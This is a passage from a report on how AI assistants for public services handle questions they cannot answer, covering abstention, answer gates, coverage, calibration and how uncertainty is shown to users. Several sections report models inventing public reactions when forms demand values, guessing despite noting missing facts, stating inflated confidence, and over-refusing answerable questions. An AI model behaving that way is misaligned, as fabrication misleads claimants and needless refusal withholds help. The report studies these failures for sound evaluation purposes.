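Asking a question first can cost less than answering or referring immediately. Suppose "no" is 85% likely to be right, so replying "no" at once costs £150 on average. The assistant could instead ask whether the carer has any expenses to deduct, which takes £1 worth of time. If 80% of carers have none, and "no" is 99% likely to be right for them, the assistant can answer them at an average cost of £10 each and refer the rest at £20 each. The average cost is then £1 + 0.8 × £10 + 0.2 × £20, or £13.

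A partial answer may work almost as well in one step: "Not unless you can deduct at least £16 a week from your earnings, for example for paid care while you work."

### How often models abstain

Without special training or instructions, language models are poor at declining questions they cannot answer. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. One is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Missing context like this is one of the benchmark's six kinds of question, and it was also the problem with the question from the pensioner who mentioned only a pension. The researchers made some of the maths and science questions by deleting the background information from ordinary test problems.

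One study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and versions of Llama with 8 to 405 billion parameters. A small Llama model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions about unknowable things, but hardly ever on medical questions that lacked the patient's details. Larger Llama models were almost no better at abstaining than smaller ones.

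Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and developers train them largely on problems with checkable answers. In the two reasoning models tested, abstention was 24% lower on average than in the ordinary models they were based on, and it fell even in maths and science. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions but not its abstention, which sometimes got worse. The working often contained doubts that the final answer left out.

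*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in newer open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than 83 people who answered a sample of the same questions. These models typically identified the missing information in the first quarter of their working but kept going. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) reports that one small model, Qwen3-4B, still gave an answer more than 40% of the time when it had noted in its working that a fact was missing. For questions with missing information, then, much of the problem is getting the model to act on the gap it has already identified.

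### Instructions and training examples

The simplest remedy is to instruct the system to abstain when it cannot answer. Li and Gu told Qwen3-4B to answer a question if the information given was sufficient and otherwise to abstain. Correct abstention rose from 47.0% to 74.8%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed.

A system can be instructed to decline questions it cannot answer, but not every model follows the instruction reliably. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, told three older OpenAI models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, then asked 100 questions without supplying any evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100, but GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. In a separate test, the two stronger models each declined one of ten questions that the supplied text did answer. Ten questions are too few to establish a rate, but they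 show that an instruction can also make a model too cautious.

Training can teach a model to abstain without being instructed to. A common method is to ask the model many questions with known answers, find the ones it gets wrong, and train it to reply "I don't know" to those. This requires a large set of graded answers, which goes out of date when the rules change or a better model replaces the old one.

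Li and Gu needed only one example and no marked answers. They used two copies of the same model and gave the abstention instruction to only one. The other copy made 32 attempts at a problem, and training moved its word probabilities towards those of the instructed copy. They repeated this ten times with the same problem, which was to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call without being given the rate for the first 16 minutes.

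Correct abstention rose to 86.1%, and the improvement extended to questions about history and graduate-level science. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and the model declined 3.2% of them. The result depended on the example used, as two other unanswerable problems produced almost no improvement. An even smaller model did worse with this training than with the instruction alone. The method teaches a model to respond to information missing from the question, which may not help it recognise information it never learned, such as a council's sofa fee.

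A useful abstention also explains what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to decline questions it could not answer and explain why. On unanswerable questions, it rivalled or beat much larger models without this training.

### Rewards that penalise errors

Reinforcement learning can build the correctness threshold into training. A developer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and the threshold value *c*, between 0 and 1, for abstaining. Answering then earns a higher reward on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *c*.

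Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that this can go badly wrong in practice. Early in training, abstaining earns *c* every time, while most attempts at a hard problem earn nothing. The model may therefore abstain more and more, until it makes so few attempts that it has no successes to learn from. With *c* at 0.4, one small model ended up abstaining on every maths problem in its training set.

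Arora and colleagues avoided this by having training maximise a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) × log(probability of a correct answer) + *c* × log(probability of not giving a wrong answer)

The logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so a model that has almost stopped giving correct answers gets a strong push to try again. On AIME, a difficult American maths competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while the share of problems solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. But the model could have solved at most 20.9% of problems before and 17.8% afterwards, so at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong, which would be far too many for a benefits service.

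Tsvilodub and colleagues used a reward that penalises a model for continuing to reason after it has determined whether any information is missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

Other attempts were less successful. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning 12 times on a 14-billion-parameter model and found no consistent benefit from any of the variations they compared. They point out that training compares several replies to the same question, so if all of them are answers rather than abstentions, a bigger penalty for answering lowers every score equally and teaches the model nothing.

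### Checks outside the model

A public body that buys its model from a supplier may be unable to train it, but it can add a gate, which is a separate check that decides whether to release an answer. One kind of gate measures agreement between repeated answers, like the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested. Hintsanen's gate combines three scores, each from 0 to 1:

- how far three answers to the same question agree;
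- how similar the answer is when the question is reworded;
- how many of the answer's main words appear in the source text.

The gate blocks the answer if the average score is below 0.45. With the gate, GPT-3.5-turbo declined all 100 questions that lacked evidence, even though it followed instructions poorly. The drawback is that the system has to write several answers for every one it shows.

The gate did badly when two sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o should have abstained on ten such questions but answered seven, because it chose one source and stuck to it. The gate's three scores were then all high enough for the answers to pass. An assistant could make the same mistake when an outdated press release contradicts a current guidance page. The instruction to abstain caught these cases, so Hintsanen recommends using it together with the gate.

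The system can check the retrieved passages before the model writes anything. For the carer's question, it would look for the earnings limit, the definition of earnings and the permitted deductions. Counting shared words is a poor substitute. When Hintsanen supplied text on the right topic that lacked the answer, GPT-4o-mini still answered two of ten questions despite the gate. A second language model could read the passages and list what is missing, but it might miss an exception that none of them mentions. For example, a page on the heating payment can look complete even if it omits the exemption for people on certain benefits.

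Software can also monitor a reasoning model as it works. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) compiled 102 expressions of uncertainty, such as "impossible to determine". Their software counts these in the model's reasoning and stops the model if they become too frequent. To set the limit, the researchers run the model on answerable questions and choose a frequency that would stop it on at most, say, 5% of such questions. They don't need unanswerable examples, which are hard to collect in advance. But the 5% guarantee holds only if people's questions resemble the ones used to set the limit, and the method needs a model whose reasoning is visible.

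### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors:

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

Coverage equals the answer rate when every question is within the system's remit. In its pilots, GOV.UK Chat had 88% coverage and a selective risk of about 10%.

Terven and colleagues show how the two numbers change together. They had a model write a short answer to each quiz question, and trained a copy of the model to judge whether such answers were right. They trained the copy on 8,000 marked answers and used 500 more to turn its scores into probabilities. The gate releases an answer only if its probability of being right is above the threshold. The results below come from 200 questions, scaled up to 1,000.

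| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer only if more than 60% sure | 435 | 345 | 220 | 44% |
| Gate, threshold 60% | 383 | 74 | 543 | 16% |
| Gate, threshold 75% | 298 | 37 | 665 | 11% |
| Gate, threshold 85% | 175 | 13 | 812 | 7% |
| Gate, threshold 90% | 101 | 2 | 897 | 2% |
| Gate, threshold 95% | 13 | 0 | 987 | 0% |

Replacing the instruction with the gate at 60% removes 271 wrong answers and loses only 52 right ones. Raising the threshold from 60% to 90% removes another 72 wrong answers but loses 282 right ones, about four for each error avoided. The higher threshold is worthwhile if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, but not if the harm and the good are equal.

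A better gate can raise coverage and lower selective risk at the same time. On a larger test of 2,000 questions, the trained gate had 31% coverage and 15% selective risk, while a simpler filter based on the original model's confidence had 20% coverage and 23% selective risk.

The trained gate did not transfer well to a second set of questions, taken from real Google searches. At a threshold of 85%, no more than about 15% of the released answers should have been wrong, but the automatic marker counted 34% as wrong. Under the scoring rule for that threshold, a system that declined every question would have scored better. Some of the answers marked wrong were correct, since a human review of 150 replies from both sets found 40 correct ones that the marker had rejected. Still, a department that buys a gate tuned on someone else's questions should test it on its own questions before trusting its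 percentages.

### When the system can search

Search gives a model more information, but also more chances to find something that resembles an answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions included "How many eggs do tigers lay?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. Each model answered with and without Wikipedia search.

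With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of the fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention dropped from 61% to 28%. The average drop for the other eight models was only about 2.5 percentage points.

The content of the search results made a much bigger difference. Models abstained on 89% to 99% of unanswerable questions when all the relevant evidence indicated that the question had no answer, but on only 16% to 20% when all of it pointed towards some answer. Evidence that a question had no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the searches found for unanswerable questions, since people mostly write about what is known. Official guidance probably has the same bias, because it explains existing rules and seldom mentions where no rule exists.

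A public body could publish more pages to make clear when no rule exists. In a similar experiment, the researchers added ten artificial documents for every question, but this raised abstention by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search ranked the documents too low. Changing the instructions worked better. Telling the models they could abstain, showing them examples, or having them first check whether the question was answerable raised abstention by 10 to 13 points. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than 2 points on average, though individual models lost up to 6.

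GPT-4o-mini also abstained less often after a series of answerable questions in the same conversation. Someone who asks an assistant several easy questions about passports and then a hard one about benefits may therefore be more likely to get a guess.

### When a form demands an answer

Much of a language model's output goes to another program, which expects a form with named fields. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how models respond when the honest entry for a field is "unknown". It showed thirteen models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and asked them to describe the public reaction. The models answered in prose, on a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or on a form that required a sentiment, a list of themes and a typical quote.

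The table shows how often each model invented a reaction, usually over 40 trials.

| Model | Prose | Form allowing "insufficient evidence" | Form requiring values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65% to 100% | 60% to 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 was almost perfectly honest in prose but fabricated when given a form, which is the clearest evidence that a form can cause fabrication. Most of the open models also invented reactions in prose, so the form can explain little of their behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% on the last form because it refused to fill it in. The refusal was honest, but a program that needs a completed form would treat it as an error.

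An instruction not to infer sentiment made no difference to four of the six models that Usman tested with the strict form. The type of field did matter in a second test, about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a mood from the fixed list in all 20 trials but never invented a quote. The quote field accepted free text, so the model could write that no quote was available.

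The queries that fetch official statistics are also forms like this. If they have no "not specified" option, the model has to pick a code for prices even when the person asked only for "GDP". Adding the option takes little work and would let the assistant ask the person a question instead, but it won't help every model. When software forced five open models to fill in the form in a valid format, with "insufficient evidence" or an empty field allowed, none of them used either option for the sentiment, themes or quote in 203 trials.

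Usman's inputs were artificial and in English, and covered only two situations. A department can easily run the same kind of test on its own forms by leaving out the evidence for a field and checking what the model enters.

### Whether newer models abstain better

Some AI models decline questions they cannot answer, but the leading models differ enormously in how often they do so. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research. Every question included the option "I abstain from answering". Each model was given two versions of each question, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place.

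The table gives approximate results for four of the models, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Right answer offered: right | Right answer offered: wrong | Right answer offered: abstained | Right answer removed: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 90% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 98% |

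Across all eight models, removing the right answer from the options raised abstention by only 5 percentage points. Wilcox and colleagues take this as a sign that models respond weakly to the lack of a valid option, and they count every abstention as an error when the right answer is available. That seems too strict, because a model that lacks the relevant finding has no way to determine whether the right answer is listed, so it should abstain in both versions. When the right answer was listed, about 8% of the answers ChatGPT Astra gave were wrong, compared with 42% for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. However, Astra's caution also led it to give 24 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Sol.

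Software wrote and checked these questions without any review by Arctic scientists, so some of the marking may be wrong. The models' scores varied widely, which is consistent with Artificial Analysis's results on how often models guess. Progress since 2025 is harder to measure because the 2026 studies that reused AbstentionBench questions tested small open models, not the leading ones. Among these small models, reasoning models were still worse at abstaining than ordinary models, but the training experiments show that developers can correct much of this.

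### Who gets no answer

A gate with one threshold for everyone may decline some people's questions far more often than others'. At a threshold of 85%, the gate built by Terven and colleagues answered 21% of the quiz questions but only 4% of those from Google searches. If a government assistant answered tax and immigration questions at such different rates, its overall answer rate would not show the gap.

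Language can have a similar effect. In the American voting test, the chatbots left questions unanswered more than twice as often in Spanish as in English. Dialect might matter too, because an unusual phrase for a benefit could make the search return weaker passages, and the gate would then block the answer. This is plausible, but AbstentionBench and PhantomFill don't test it, since both are in English and neither compares dialects.

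It is reasonable for a system to decline more questions in a language where it is less accurate, but people who use that language then have to wait for a helpline while others get an answer in seconds. Lowering the threshold for answering them would produce more wrong answers, which is worse, so the better remedy is to improve the search or the guidance in their language. To find such gaps, a public body could have people rewrite a few hundred real questions in different languages and dialects, then compare coverage and selective risk for each version.

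### What a public service should say instead

An assistant should ask a clarifying question only if the reply could change its answer. A carer who earns £180 a week is under the limit with or without deductions, so asking about them would waste time. A carer who earns £220 is under the limit only if their deductions are large enough, so the assistant should ask.

When the assistant can't answer, the wording should match what it has actually established. These replies are illustrative.

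| What the system has established | Suitable reply |
|---|---|
| An official page states that no such rule exists | "There is no upper age limit for Carer's Allowance. This page confirms it." |
| Officials have confirmed that the guidance does not cover the point | "The guidance doesn't cover this, but there may still be a rule. The Carer's Allowance Unit can tell you." |
| The search found nothing adequate | "I couldn't find this. The answer may be on the Carer's Allowance pages, or you can call the helpline." |

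The most harmful mistake would be to say that a rule does not exist when the search only failed to find it. If the search missed the passage on deductions, a carer might read that no deductions exist and give up a valid claim. Software could prevent many such errors by allowing an answer to say that no rule exists only when a retrieved passage supports it.

It is hard to tell whether the guidance lacks the answer or the search missed it, because the search returns no useful passage in either case. The safe default reply is therefore "I couldn't find this." Officials could review the questions the assistant declines, list the real gaps in the guidance and fill those that come up most often. Subjects the operator has blocked need a separate reply, as the America.gov episode suggests.

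A handover should pass on the original question, any clarifications and the passages found, so that the person doesn't have to start again. It also needs enough staff. At the answer rate from GOV.UK Chat's pilots, the assistant would leave 1,800 of 15,000 questions within its remit unanswered. At ten minutes each, advisers would need 300 hours to handle them. Without those hours, people would wait longer after a referral, which lowers the threshold at which the assistant should answer by itself.

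## Measuring and stating how sure an answer is

An assistant that answers only when it is at least 90% likely to be right needs a good estimate of that likelihood. Readers could use the same estimate to decide whether to check an answer before acting on it. There are several ways to get this estimate from a language model, but many of the estimates are too high, and even the better methods can miss an error caused by using the wrong page.

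### Calibration, with ten answers

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, at every level of confidence. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct, and of those it gives with 60% confidence, 60% should be. In simplified form, the standard definition used by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, is:

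P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* that the system states

Calibration depends on the questions. A system that is calibrated on passport questions may still be badly overconfident about Carer's Allowance.

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions about benefits. It is 90% confident in five answers, of which four are right, and 60% confident in the other five, of which two are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

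ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The gaps here are 10 and 20 percentage points, and each group has half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

The Brier score treats each answer separately. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the ten answers is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25, so the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.225. Lower is better on both measures.

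The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the assistant's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which neither of the previous measures shows directly. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidence levels would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The table shows the effect of stating different confidence levels for the same ten answers.

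| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five answers, 60% for the other five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% for the first five, 40% for the other five | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

An assistant that gets six of ten answers right and states 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence score doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. With a confidence threshold of 75%, it would decline all ten questions, while the assistant in the last row would answer five and get four right.

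Going from the first row to the last is called recalibration. It corrects the numbers but leaves the answers in the same order, so improving the ranking requires a better signal. Terven and colleagues recalibrated the scores that the model Qwen3-14B gave its own quiz answers. The Brier score improved from 0.314 to 0.189, but the AUC, which measures ranking, stayed at 0.779.

The Brier score also rewards a system for stating an answer's true chance of being right. If that chance is *q* and the system states *p*, the answer's average score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. ECE does not have this property, and it changes with the width of the groups because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group can cancel out.

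### Where an estimate can come from

Software can score a whole answer by combining the probabilities that the model gave to each word. This takes almost no extra computation, but many commercial services do not reveal the probabilities. The score also depends on wording, since "£35,000" and "The limit is £35,000" are the same answer with different probabilities.

Kim and Kang (2026) show in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* how unstable these confidence scores are. They kept each answer the same and changed only the text before it. The average score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

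The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, but the percentage is generated text and may not match the model's internal probabilities. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can have well-calibrated word probabilities and poorly calibrated percentages, or the reverse.

Semantic entropy extends the consistency checks described earlier by grouping repeated answers according to their meaning. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) calculates it as follows:

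1. The model answers the question *k* times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second, smaller model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.
3. The share of answers in each group serves as that group's probability, *p*.
4. The entropy is H = −Σ *p* log *p*, and dividing it by log *k* gives a result between 0 and 1.

Suppose an assistant gives five answers to a question about the income limit for the heating payment. Four give £35,000 in different words, and one gives £30,000. The entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50, and dividing by ln 5 gives 0.31. The result would be 0 if all five agreed and 1 if all five differed.

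Researchers can also train a small classifier, or probe, to recognise patterns of activity inside the network that accompany wrong answers. This needs access to the model's internals, which a department that rents a commercial model won't have. A trained verifier, such as the gate that Terven and colleagues built, needs thousands of marked examples but no access to the model that wrote the answer.

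### How well the methods work

Three more studies compare probes with sampling. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) looked for invented details in short and long answers. The table groups results by test. Comparisons between groups mean little because the models and questions differ.

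| Test | Method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kang, four question sets | Word probabilities | 0.57 to 0.76, depending on the prompt |
| | Stated percentage | 0.70 |
| Terven and colleagues, quiz questions | Model judges its own answer | 0.78 |
| | Trained verifier | 0.85 |
| *The Confidence Manifold*, misconceptions | Semantic entropy | 0.58 |
| | Probes | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| *Real-Time Detection*, short answers, two models | Semantic entropy | 0.91 and 0.81 |
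| | Best probes | Above 0.96 |

Semantic entropy is good at detecting wrong answers to trivia questions but bad at detecting misconceptions. A model's guesses tend to differ when it hasn't learned an obscure fact, but a model that has learned a popular error repeats it every time. A model would probably also repeat an outdated benefit rate that appears all over the web.

Probes look best, but some of their scores are suspiciously high. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA, where sampling did no better than chance. That test supplies ready-made right and wrong answers, so a probe may have learned to tell them apart by style. Long answers are also harder for probes to check. In *Real-Time Detection*, probes that wrongly flagged 10% of sound details caught at most about 70% of the invented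 ones.

A public body that uses a commercial model will mostly have to rely on repeated sampling, a verifier or the confidence percentages the model states. Prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), but combining those percentages with sampling can help.

### The percentages that models state

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question three times and stated its confidence in each answer as a percentage. Some questions required calculation or exact recall of a book. Others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

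| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, although all five answered more than half of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, had by far the worst calibration. This matters because such small, cheap models are tempting for a busy public service. The best models did about as well as the volunteer, who had internet access but only a minute per question.

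How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on the difficulty of the questions. In a preregistered study of 11 somewhat older models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. In a study of much harder problems, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), a leading model estimated its chances of resolving 87 mathematical conjectures. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only 10%. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.351, whereas stating 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. However, the model tended to give higher chances to the conjectures it went on to resolve, so its ranking was of some use.

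The same stated confidence can mean different levels of accuracy in different models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested how well recent models read values from charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 98%, and 97% of its answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's also averaged 98%, but only 84% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5's averaged 89%, and 97% of its answers were right. A reader who relied on stated confidence would have trusted Gemini more than Fable, although Fable was more accurate. A department that changes its model therefore needs to recalibrate its confidence thresholds.

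### What later training does to calibration

The decline in calibration that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 also occurs in newer open models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared six base models with versions trained further to follow instructions, using the probabilities that the models assigned to the options in a multiple-choice test. After the further training, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, but average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

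How a model is trained affects how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations. They took 50 answers to each question and measured the model's confidence as the share of answers with the most common meaning. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. In one family of models, calibration remained good after training on example answers but not after training on people's preferences between answers. The researchers attribute this to the reward for preferred answers, which, unlike learning to predict text, does not necessarily penalise misplaced confidence.

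Written reasoning also worsened calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. When a base model reasoned through a maths problem 50 times, the right answer might be the most common one but appear in only a modest share of attempts. The most common answer was then more reliable than the level of agreement suggested.

Developers can undo some of the damage. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that small models were most overconfident when trained with a reward for correctness alone, and less so when the reward resembled a Brier score. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), extra training cut the ECE of one estimate from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 also scored well on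 ConfidenceBench, which shows that a model can still state useful percentages after extensive later training.

A simpler method doesn't require retraining the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was about 18 percentage points higher for an answer presented as their own than for the same answer presented as the user's. An assistant could therefore write its answer, paste it into a new request as if a member of the public had suggested it, and ask how likely it is to be right. In the tests, this lowered the ECE of the stated percentages by 0.18 on average.

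### When the answer comes from a search

An assistant with a search system also has a score for how similar the question is to the best passage. This score measures whether the two are about the same subject, though it can look like confidence in the answer. If someone on Universal Credit asks about repaying the heating payment, their question will very closely match the page that leaves out their exemption.

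Sampling has a related weakness, because the repeated answers may all come from the same wrong page. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) gives the example of a question asking which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument, honours. The correct answer is Seti I. The search fixed on Ramesses II, who has a temple nearby, and all five answers named him. Semantic entropy was zero, the same as for a perfectly reliable answer.

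Such errors were common. With ordinary search, 59% of 280 wrong answers showed no disagreement across five samples, compared with 42% of 339 with a search that used a network of linked facts. On one set of questions, increasing the number of samples from five to 20 only reduced the share of ordinary-search errors with no disagreement from 79% to 68%. The rates varied widely, though, and on a set of clinical questions ordinary search produced only one such error out of 11. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is now old, but a newer one that receives the same wrong page each time could fail in the same way.

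A system can detect some of these errors by checking whether the retrieved text supports the answer. In the temple example, the passages contradicted the answer. Julka also tried accepting an answer only if the samples agreed, the passages supported it and the linked facts led to it. This raised accuracy from 70% to 92%, but the system accepted only 8% of its answers, far too few for a public service.

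In *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2025) alter the steps of the search and reasoning and check whether the answer changes. A government assistant could similarly reword its search or leave out the top page. An answer that stays the same through these changes deserves more confidence than one that is repeated five times from one page. This test would still not expose a mistake that every official page repeats, such as the faulty guidance for carers.

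### Uncertainty that belongs to the statistic

An assistant can be certain that it has found the right figure even when the figure itself is uncertain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated, from a survey of employers, that the country gained 147,000 jobs in June 2025. The bureau put the 90% confidence interval for a monthly change at about 136,000 either way, so the interval ran from a gain of about 11,000 jobs to about 283,000.

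The bureau cut the estimate to 14,000 a month later, and then to a loss of 13,000. That last figure is outside the original interval, which covers only sampling error, the chance differences that arise because the survey reaches some employers and not others. Late replies and new seasonal adjustments also cause revisions. A reader in July 2025 therefore needed both the interval and a note that the figure was provisional.

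Answering "I'm 99% sure that the US gained 147,000 jobs" would have mixed up the two kinds of uncertainty, because the assistant could be 99% sure only that the bureau had published that number. A better answer would have been: "The first estimate is a gain of 147,000 jobs, with a 90% confidence interval of about 11,000 to 283,000. The bureau will revise it over the next two months."

More capable models can reduce the first kind of uncertainty, but only the statistical agency can reduce the second, for example with a larger survey. The agency should therefore supply the interval and the provisional label along with the figure. SDMX, the standard behind StatGPT's queries, has a code for marking a value as provisional. If the agency fills it in, ordinary software can display the label without relying on a model to include it.

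The answers to some questions remain uncertain even with perfect data. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the real chances from official US life tables. Even the best possible guesses would have fallen within the specified range only 57% of the time.

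The five reasoning models' average confidence, 53.5%, was close to their success rate of 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 66.5% and a success rate of 52.8%. For guesses that had to be within one year, the 11 models were 34% confident on average, while the true chance was about 10%. A good model can therefore convey the uncertainty in an official table fairly accurately, but weaker ones may present a population's odds as something close to a prediction about one person.

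### What readers do with a warning

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested three ways of showing a model's uncertainty. They gave 192 American graduates eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. Each of the others saw a percentage bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the less certain words. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

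| Display | Agreed with the model | Own final answer right | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Words | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed how often people were right. Shaded words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own answers but not their trust in the model's. In every group, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

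The diagram also made people less likely to check answers. They opened a link on 32% of questions with the diagram, compared with 56% without any display, perhaps because the diagram felt like a check in itself. That would be a serious drawback for a service such as GOV.UK Chat, which relies on people following links to the full guidance.

The researchers deliberately kept the model's own estimates, which are often too confident even when the answer is wrong. A bar that shows little uncertainty beside a wrong answer can't warn anyone, so the study doesn't show that good estimates would be useless. The result suggests that a department should measure its assistant's calibration before showing percentages to the public.

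How a system words its uncertainty can affect how much people rely on its answers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. They also cite a study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about the limits of language models reduced excessive trust. That is better evidence for disclaimers than Gosciak and colleagues found in their review of earlier research, but it leaves open whether people still notice a disclaimer after seeing it many times.

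Readers seem to mind false confidence. For *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), 193 people tried to provoke errors from chatbots and then rated the chatbots from −1 to +1. The average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for the reliability of sources, and only 0.09 for freedom from misleading presentation. These ratings are people's opinions of the answers, which nobody checked for accuracy.

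### Whether constant hedging teaches people to ignore it

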